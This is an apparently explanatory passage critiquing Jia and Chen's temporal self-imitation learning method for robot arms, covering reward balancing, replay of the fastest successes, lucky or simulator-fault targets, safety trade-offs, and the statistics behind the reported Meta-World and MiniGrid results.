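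How much this matters depends on the size of the dense rewards. In the version of their paper that covers only robot manipulation, Jia and Chen multiply these rewards by 0.1 to balance them with the success reward. If MTBench's retuned rewards still have a maximum of 10, c can be at most 1, so an arm that finishes on target never earns less than one that hovers. If the MTBench average of 6.9 points per step does not already include this scaling, it becomes 0.69, which is slightly above the ordinary threshold of 0.5 instead of nearly 14 times it. In that case, the incentive to hover was much weaker in these experiments than the raw MTBench figures suggest, and TSIL's larger success reward may have been enough to remove it for arms that finish on time.

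### The five fastest successes

The store keeps up to five successes per configuration, and a new one replaces the slowest only if it is faster. Age makes no difference, so a 30-step success from the first round stays until the same arm has produced five faster ones, however far the policy has drifted. The dense rewards don't affect the ranking either, so the quick insertion ranks above the slow one at any value of c.

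Jia and Chen call this store small, but they also list its memory use as a limitation. With 6,400 arms, it can hold 32,000 episodes (five per arm), or up to 4.8 million steps. The training budget gives each arm about 52 full-length episodes, so five of that length are nearly a tenth of its experience.

A stored episode may date from a time when the target was longer. Before each replay, the program relabels the episode as if the arm had performed it under the current target. It changes the target input and the final success reward but keeps the observations, actions, elapsed times and dense rewards. For example, a success at step 60 earned 200 points when it set the record. After the target falls to 30, the same episode earns 150.

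Without relabelling, the algorithm would compare an old episode's return under a lenient target with the critic's estimate under a strict one, so slow successes from early in training would look better than they are.

### What the policy copies

As in Oh and colleagues' original method, the program copies only stored steps with a positive gap, which here is the relabelled return minus the critic's estimate. TSIL also gives each stored episode an efficiency weight:

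w = 1 + min(D/T, 1)

The fastest success for a configuration has a weight of 2. With a target of 30, a success at step 130 has a weight of about 1.23. Failed attempts, which can enter the store early in training, have a weight of 1.

The program adds a self-imitation loss to PPO's own loss:

L = L_PPO + 0.05 · average of [ −w · gap · log π(a|s) + (0.05/2) · gap² ]

The two terms in the brackets are the policy loss and critic loss of ordinary self-imitation, with the weight w applied to the first. The critic term has very little influence because its overall coefficient is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, while PPO's own critic loss has a coefficient of 4. Replay therefore changes the policy much more directly than it changes the critic.

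The preference for speed comes mostly from the gap between the return and the critic's estimate, because discounting reduces the success reward more when success comes later. The efficiency weight contributes less. Suppose the only reward is for success and the critic estimates the return at the start as 50. The gap is about 122 for the stored 30-step success and 14 for the 130-step one, a ratio of nearly nine. The weight raises that ratio to about 14.

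Each update uses 20,480 stored steps and as many new ones. Jia and Chen sample whole episodes, so the policy practises complete routes instead of isolated movements. They say this stops slower episodes from diluting the fastest ones. But if the program draws both successes equally often, the slow one still supplies more than four times as many steps. Even if it draws them in proportion to their weights, which favour the fast one, the slow one supplies more than twice as many. The slow episode's steps change the policy less because their gaps are small, and they are removed from the store once the arm has five faster successes.

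### When copying stops

As in ordinary self-imitation, the gap is meant to close once the policy performs as well as the stored episode. But it can also close because the reward favours slowness. At c = 2, suppose the critic has learned that the arm's slow behaviour has a return of 255.7 from the start, while the stored quick success has a return of 227.9. The gap at the start is then zero, so the policy stops copying the quick success's first movement. If the slow arm passes through the same positions at the same times before it slows down, the later gaps are zero too, and the fastest success has no effect on the policy even though it stays at the top of the store.

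At c = 1, the critic's estimate for the slow behaviour would be 159.9, about 40 below the return of the quick success. Ordinary self-imitation would have no such gap at that dense reward. The larger success reward lets replay favour the fast episode. Keeping that episode would not be enough, because the program still decides what to copy by comparing returns.

This follows from the equations, but Jia and Chen do not report a case of it. They describe the disappearing gap as a useful feature that turns off replay once the policy has caught up. A researcher could check which explanation applies by looking at the arm's completion times when the gap reaches zero. If they are close to the target, the policy has caught up, but if they are still far above it, the critic has learned to assign a higher value to the slow behaviour.

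### High-return attempts as a fallback

An arm that has succeeded only once has four empty places in its store. To keep early training stable, the program fills them with the arm's highest-return attempts from the same configuration, including failures. If one of these attempts ran out of time, the program adds the critic's estimate of later reward to its return, as it does for new episodes.

This fallback can bring back the behaviour that TSIL is meant to prevent. A hovering attempt has a high dense return, so it is a likely choice. At c = 1 it collects 105.7 points by step 150. If the critic gives an estimate of v at both the start and the end, the gap at the start is

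105.7 + 0.471·v − v

This is positive whenever v is below 200, the full value of hovering forever. An arm could therefore copy its own hovering until its critic learned that full value. Giving failures a lower weight reduces this effect but does not remove it.

The fallback ends for each arm after its fifth success. Jia and Chen describe it as a measure for very early training, and on an easy task it probably is. But an arm that succeeds once in ten attempts would need about 50 attempts to get there, which is nearly its whole training.

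An arm that never succeeds gets little from TSIL because its target stays at 150 and its store contains only failures. Jia and Chen acknowledge that the method does not solve the problem of reaching a first success, which still depends on exploration and the dense rewards.

### Targets for unseen configurations

After training, Jia and Chen test each policy from newly chosen starting positions. These have no record to serve as a target, but the policy still needs one as an input. One option is to use a target from the most similar configurations in training.

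At this stage the target no longer affects any reward or update, but it can still affect how the arm moves. Borrowing a target works well if small changes in the starting position barely change the time needed, but sometimes they change it a lot. If the peg lies a centimetre closer to a wall, for instance, the arm may have to approach it from the other side and take 60 steps instead of 30. The policy would then receive a short target for a starting position that needs more time, a combination that may have been rare in training.

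### When the fastest success was luck

The target depends on a single episode. Suppose the robot drops the peg, which bounces off the rim into the hole at step 12. The robot may never repeat this, but the target for that configuration stays at 12 for the rest of training.

An impossible target set by one lucky bounce weakens the preference for speed among achievable attempts. A success at step 30 now earns 140 points instead of 200, and a success at step 130 earns 109 instead of 123. At c = 1 their returns are about 148.4 and 152.7, so the slow success has the higher return again. It now moves ahead once c exceeds about 0.94, instead of 1.59.

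The lucky episode also stays in the store with the highest weight. With only the success reward, its return from the start is about 188, while an arm that reliably finishes at step 30 has a return of about 120. The arm cannot repeat the bounce, so this gap never closes. Replay therefore keeps moving the policy towards dropping the peg, while PPO moves it away whenever a new attempt fails.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyses a related problem in programs that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. To reach a desired return, these programs choose the actions that came before that return in the recordings. In one example, a safe action always gives 1 point, while a gamble sometimes gives 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Among the recorded episodes that earned 1 point, a third used the gamble. A program that copies those episodes therefore gambles a third of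 the time and averages −0.17 points. Paster and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, such programs can reliably reach only outcomes that don't depend on luck in the environment.

Unlike these programs, TSIL is partly protected because PPO keeps learning from new attempts, including those where the risky move fails. But TSIL's store has the same bias, since it records the successful bounce and leaves out the failed drops.

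Two features of Jia and Chen's targets limit the damage from an occasional fluke. An arm that misses an impossible target still earns at least 100 points for success. Each target also applies to only one configuration, so one lucky episode among 6,400 arms leaves the other targets unchanged. The affected arm has less incentive to finish quickly, but all the arms share one policy, and the other arms' experience far outweighs its own.

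These features give less protection if the luck comes from a simulator fault that any arm can exploit. For example, the simulator might sometimes let a hard push force the peg through the side of the block. Once one arm does this, replay makes the movement more likely in the shared policy, so other arms will try it too, and their separate targets will all drop because of the same fault. If the trick works reliably, the policy will learn it and appear very fast in simulation but fail on a real robot.

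TSIL could set a less fragile target by using the median time of the fastest episodes it already stores. If an arm's five fastest times are 12, 29, 30, 31 and 33 steps, the median is 30, and the 12-step bounce barely affects it. Paster and colleagues similarly group episodes by features that don't depend on luck and use each group's average return instead of a single result. In their gambling example, this raises the average score from −0.02 to the maximum of 1. With a median, TSIL would respond more slowly to real improvements, because the arm would have to repeat a faster solution before the target changed. A median also wouldn't help with a simulator fault that the arm can repeat, so someone would have to look for such faults by watching the fastest episodes.

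### When slower is safer

TSIL can also make an arm hurry too much, even when its fast successes are genuine. In the earlier example, the arm drops a glass half the time when it hurries. Under the ordinary success reward, careful carrying has a higher average return than hurrying, 52.1 to 43.0. Under TSIL, the first hurried success sets the target at 30, and hurrying then has the higher average return, 86.0 to 64.1.

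TSIL lowers the success rate above which hurrying is worthwhile from about 61% under the ordinary reward to about 37%. The store makes the problem worse, because it ranks the hurried successes first and leaves out the drops once it has five successes. A penalty of more than about 51 points per dropped glass would make careful carrying the better choice again. But replay would still favour the hurried successes, because the penalty applies only to episodes in which the glass falls.

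Jia and Chen list this as a limitation because some uses of a robot may call for slower, safer, smoother or more stable behaviour. They suggest that future systems first learn to complete a task reliably and efficiently, then combine the temporal targets with other measures. That order works if the fast behaviour is a good starting point for the safe one, but it may not be if speed depends on handling the object differently. For example, an arm that has learned to throw a cube into a box would have to learn a new movement to place it gently.

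In their set-up, the policy chooses hand movements 60 times a second, and a separate controller turns them into joint movements, up to a maximum speed. This prevents some extreme motions, but an arm moving below the limit can still hit the table hard or jerk a full cup.

A designer could instead change what counts as a success. The program could store an episode only if the contact force stayed below a limit and the object remained upright. The target would then be the shortest time for an acceptable attempt. This works for qualities that the simulator can measure within one episode. It would not help with the glass, because every hurried success looks acceptable and the risk can be seen only in how often the same movement fails. To account for that risk, the program would have to repeat a fast success several times from the same start before using it to set a target.

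## What the temporal self-imitation experiments found

Jia and Chen tested TSIL on 15 Meta-World manipulation tasks with dense rewards and 15 MiniGrid tasks that reward only success. They trained each method three times on each task, with different random seeds. The June 2026 version of their paper had only the Meta-World tasks. The MiniGrid tasks, added in the revised paper, help separate distraction from forgetting. An agent that earns nothing for partial progress cannot raise its return by taking longer, so any gain on these tasks has to come from better learning.

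### The methods compared

All seven methods are built on PPO. They differ in their rewards, the policy's inputs and whether training replays old episodes.

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Nothing |
| Step penalty | Subtracts a small fixed amount at every step |
| Dense-to-sparse | Removes the dense rewards halfway through training |
| SIL | Replays episodes with high returns |
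| Fixed target | Adds the elapsed time and a target that never changes |
| Adaptive target | Lowers the target to the fastest success from the same start |
| TSIL | Uses the adaptive target and replays the fastest successes |

The fixed target is the full horizon of 150 steps in the manipulation-only version. If this method uses the same success reward formula as TSIL, every success meets the target and earns 200 points instead of 100. That makes it a useful control, because TSIL can also give up to 200 points and might do better for that reason alone.

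Jia and Chen measured success rates during training and from new starting configurations. They also measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a method reaches a high success rate early, and the normalised completion time, which counts a failure as taking the full horizon.

### Results in ordinary training

TSIL had the best overall results on both sets of tasks. On Meta-World, it succeeded in 95.1% of attempts, with an average normalised completion time of 33.4%, or about 50 steps. If failures count as 150 steps each, successful attempts took about 45 steps on average, or three quarters of a second.

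The step penalty and the dense-to-sparse schedule improved some measures but stayed well behind the methods with adaptive targets. Neither was a strong version of its kind. The penalty was 0.067 points per step on Meta-World and only 0.01 in the manipulation-only version. In the peg example, TSIL's success reward keeps the 30-step success worth more than the 130-step one until the dense reward reaches about 1.59 per step. A step penalty would need to be about 1.09 to do the same, 16 times the Meta-World penalty. The result is evidence against very small penalties, and a well-tuned one might have come closer to TSIL.

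The schedule had a different disadvantage because it kept the dense rewards for 25 million steps. An arm could spend half its training learning to linger, and then had to finish learning without guidance from those rewards. Jia and Chen make the same point in explaining the results. Switching earlier, or once the arm succeeded reliably, might have worked better.

The fixed target raised the training success rate above plain PPO's on both sets of tasks. On Meta-World, the larger success reward could explain this, since doubling it raises the delay threshold from 0.5 to 1 per step. On MiniGrid, doubling the only reward doesn't change how policies rank, so the elapsed-time input is a more likely cause.

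Replacing the fixed target with an adaptive one improved success rates, learning speed and completion times. If both methods use the same formula, larger rewards cannot explain this gain, because the adaptive target never gives a larger reward for a given success, and gives a smaller one only when the arm misses its target. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that tightening the target helps. TSIL, which adds replay to the adaptive target, performed better still.

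The arms also did well from starting configurations they had not trained on, where the program has to estimate a target. Jia and Chen conclude that the estimated targets generalise, but a policy that ignored its target could succeed just as often. Testing the same trained policy with targets that are much too short or too long would show whether the target affects its speed.

### SIL with and without dense rewards

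SIL improved success and learning speed on MiniGrid but remained weak on Meta-World. Jia and Chen attribute the difference to SIL's ranking by return, which favours fast successes on MiniGrid but can favour slow successes or hovering on Meta-World.

Oh and colleagues found that SIL can be effective with dense rewards in simulated robot tasks. Most of those tasks involved locomotion, in which a robot has to keep moving and has no goal it could delay reaching. SIL's weakness on Meta-World may come from the combination of dense rewards and episodes that end at success.

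However, MiniGrid and Meta-World also differ in batch size and in how the policy chooses its movements. The small MiniGrid batches are much more likely to miss a rare success, so replay can help more there. To isolate the effect of the rewards, a researcher could run SIL on Meta-World twice, ranking and weighting stored episodes by total return in one run and by the success reward alone in the other.

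The two versions of the paper also seem to use different SIL baselines. In the manipulation-only version, SIL had the same adaptive target, number of stored episodes and replay loss weight as TSIL, but it kept high-return episodes instead of fast ones, sampled single steps instead of whole episodes, and did not give faster episodes more weight. The revised paper groups SIL with plain PPO and the step penalty as the methods most prone to distraction, which suggests that its SIL baseline used the ordinary success reward. If so, the gap between SIL and TSIL in the revised paper reflects both the adaptive target and the choice of episodes to replay.

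The earlier comparison is a fairer test of the two kinds of replay, and its results were less one-sided. When training was disturbed, both generally made the arms more robust. TSIL did best under the most severe disturbances to the updates, but SIL could match it when the store contained few fast successes. The adaptive target may have narrowed the gap, because it can also give a quick success a higher return than a slow one.

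### Which episodes PPO reinforced

To find out which kinds of episode PPO was reinforcing, Jia and Chen added up the positive advantages in each training episode. Let m be this sum for one episode, T its length and ρ its discounted dense return, rescaled so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. They calculated four totals, each as a share of all the positive advantage:

- success: m for every successful episode
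- fast success: m × (1 − T/150) for every successful episode
- slow failure: m × T/150 for every failed episode
- reward-distracted: m × ρ × T/150 for every episode

The table shows the results of these formulas for the three peg attempts, assuming a dense reward of 1 per step and no other episodes in the data. Each figure is the share of that attempt's positive advantage that counts towards the measure.

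| Episode | Success | Fast success | Slow failure | Reward-distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at step 30 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Success at step 130 | 100% | 13% | 0% | 76% |
| Hovering to step 150 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With the adaptive target, PPO's positive advantages soon went mostly to fast successes, and little went to slow failures or reward-distracted behaviour. Failed attempts with high dense returns kept receiving positive advantages under the fixed target. Plain PPO, the step penalty and SIL were much more prone to this, while the dense-to-sparse schedule partly reduced it. Jia and Chen show the pattern in detail for inserting a peg from the side and summarise it over all 15 Meta-World tasks.

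The reward-distracted measure mixes hovering failures with slow successes, as the table shows. Episode length also affects it twice, because longer episodes have more time to collect dense rewards. A method that makes successful arms faster will lower this measure even if it does nothing about hovering. The slow-failure measure is a better guide to hovering because it excludes successes.

Positive advantages in a failed episode can also reflect useful actions rather than distraction. If an arm grips the peg well and then drops it, PPO should reinforce the grip and discourage the drop. The measures count only positive advantages, so they include the grip and leave out the drop. An episode can therefore add to the slow-failure total even when PPO makes its outcome less likely overall.

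The share of positive advantage that comes from successes also rises as an arm improves. If every episode contained the same amount of positive advantage, an arm that succeeds 50% of the time would get 50% of its positive advantage from successes, and one that succeeds 95% of the time would get 95%, even if PPO treated both kinds of episode the same way in each arm. Part of the adaptive target's better score may therefore be a result of its higher success rate, not a cause of it. Comparing the average positive advantage per episode between arms with the same success rate would help to separate cause from result.

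These measurements fit the distraction account, particularly the finding that failed high-return attempts kept receiving positive advantages under the fixed target. However, they don't include a comparison of total returns.

### Training with noisy updates and missing rewards

Jia and Chen also made training worse on purpose to see whether replay would help the policy retain its successes. On both sets of tasks, they added noise to the policy's updates and loosened PPO's clipping. On Meta-World, they also removed the dense rewards from some episodes. The manipulation-only version gives these settings and includes a fourth test with a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the networks larger.

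| Disturbance | Values tested | Normal value |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, as a multiple of the update's typical size | 5, 10, 20 | 0 |
| PPO's clipping limit, ε | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Chance that an episode has no dense rewards | 40%, 60%, 80% | 0% |
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0005 |

In the revised paper, every disturbance made the adaptive target without replay perform much worse. TSIL had the best overall results. On MiniGrid, SIL stayed competitive and slightly beat the adaptive target on several measures, but on Meta-World it did even worse than the adaptive target.

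The noise was severe. The gradient is the direction and size of the adjustment PPO would otherwise make. When the noise is 5 times the gradient's typical size, the cosine of the angle between the noisy direction and the original one is about 0.2, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. At 20 times, it is about 0.05. An arm can still learn because random errors partly cancel over thousands of adjustments, but ordinary training should rarely be this noisy.

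The noise test may also favour replay. The program scales the noise to the size of PPO's policy gradient. If that measure leaves out the self-imitation loss, as the description suggests, replay adds a second learning signal without adding noise. Some of TSIL's lead over the adaptive target could then come from a higher signal-to-noise ratio. A fairer test would scale the noise to the whole update.

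Removing the dense rewards from some episodes makes the rewards less predictable, because nothing in the arm's input shows whether the current episode includes them. It also reduces the average reward for hovering. If hovering normally earns 1 point per step and 80% of episodes have no dense rewards, the average is 0.2, which is below even the ordinary threshold of 0.5. The adaptive target's poor results in this test are therefore more likely to come from weaker guidance and noisier advantages than from a stronger incentive to hover.

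Missing dense rewards are a particular problem for SIL because they change how it ranks episodes. With the ordinary success reward, a hovering attempt that receives dense rewards of 1 per step has a return of 105.7 by step 150, while a 30-step success in an episode without dense rewards has a return of 86.0. SIL would rank the failure above the success because only the failure received dense rewards. TSIL ranks successes by completion time, so missing rewards cannot change their order in its store.

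Jia and Chen interpret the adaptive target's decline as forgetting, and suggest that the policy may repeatedly lose and rediscover its successes. But a low score could also mean that the disturbed policy never learned the task well. To tell these explanations apart, they would need to test saved copies of the policy from different points in training.

A comparison of TSIL and SIL at four stages of training comes closer to this. Jia and Chen mapped how likely different versions of the policy were to repeat the stored fast successes, then checked which way each method's updates moved the policy. TSIL's updates moved it more directly towards versions that would repeat them, as expected, since its replay loss trains the policy to do that. More usefully, success stayed high with TSIL in an example where SIL did not reliably preserve it. This is consistent with forgetting in an individual run,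 but it does not show how common the problem is across tasks.

### Giving faster successes more weight

TSIL gives more weight to actions from faster episodes when it imitates them. To test this weighting, Jia and Chen removed it in Meta-World experiments but still replayed the fastest successes.

| Method | Success rate | Normalised completion time |
|---|---|---|
| TSIL | 95.1% ± 4.8 | 33.4% ± 3.1 |
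| TSIL without the weights | 89.3% ± 5.0 | 38.6% ± 4.7 |

The values after ± are standard deviations across tasks and training runs. The 5.8-point gap in success is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It is only a little larger than either standard deviation, but because it is a difference between averages over many runs, it should be compared with its standard error. Even if the 15 tasks count as only 15 independent results for each method, the gap is about three times its standard error.

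Most of the improvement in completion time seems to come from fewer failures. If the times and success rates come from the same attempts, and each failure counts as 150 steps, successful attempts took about 45 steps with the weights and 47 without. Raising the success rate from 89.3% to 95.1% would alone account for about three quarters of the gain in normalised time.

Removing the weights also changes how strongly the policy copies stored episodes overall. If the version without weights uses 1 for every episode, the policy copies the fastest success half as strongly, because that episode normally has a weight of 2. Raising the overall weight on the replay loss might then recover much of the benefit without any preference for speed. The test supports the weights as Jia and Chen used them, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from favouring faster episodes or from copying stored episodes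 more strongly.

### How the scores were calculated

Jia and Chen score each training run by the saved policy with the best success rate in the last 10% of training, which is about 24 rounds on Meta-World. The best of many scores tends to be above the usual level. If a policy's success rate varied independently between rounds, with a standard deviation of 3 points around a steady average, the best of 24 rounds would be about 6 points above that average.

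This rule could favour the other methods more than TSIL, because choosing the best round raises the score of a less stable policy more. It can also hide forgetting near the end of training. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time at the start of the last 10% of training and falls to 50% by the end would still score about 90%. The area under the learning curve includes the decline, but a late drop changes it little because it averages over the whole run.

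Joshi and colleagues instead average the success rate over the last five rounds of training, use ten training runs per method, and report confidence intervals. Jia and Chen use only three runs per task, or 45 runs per method across the 15 tasks in each benchmark. The 45 runs are a reasonable basis for comparing averages, but three are too few to rank methods on a single task. Jia and Chen's standard deviations also combine differences between tasks with differences between runs, so they don't show how consistently a method performs on one task.

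Plain PPO succeeded about 87% of the time on the ten tasks that Joshi and colleagues used, which shows that it can learn many MTBench tasks well. That rate is not directly comparable with TSIL's 95.1%, because the tasks differ and Jia and Chen trained a separate policy for each one. Joshi and colleagues also used a billion steps, an average of 100 million per task, which is twice Jia and Chen's budget per task.

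If the rewards in the TSIL experiments were tuned for episodes that continue after success, some of plain PPO's weakness could come from ending episodes at success. The experiments did not test plain PPO with the same dense rewards and episodes that continue after success. If plain PPO finished nearly as quickly under those conditions as a policy trained with TSIL, changing the ending rule would be a simpler remedy for distraction.

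All the TSIL results come from simulation. The Meta-World policy receives the objects' exact positions, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors. Jia and Chen report that the trained arms made fewer unnecessary movements, made some movements at the same time and used momentum to finish sooner. Such movements may depend on how the simulator models friction and contact. Their earlier work on time as a control input included real robots, and a similar test of TSIL would show whether the fastest simulated successes still work when the peg slips or the camera misjudges its position.

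The paper is a preprint, and no independent replication or detailed critique seems to have appeared. Jia and Chen designed the method, chose 15 of the 50 Meta-World tasks and set up the competing methods. Another group could test the main claims by tuning the step penalty for each task and giving SIL the same adaptive target as TSIL.
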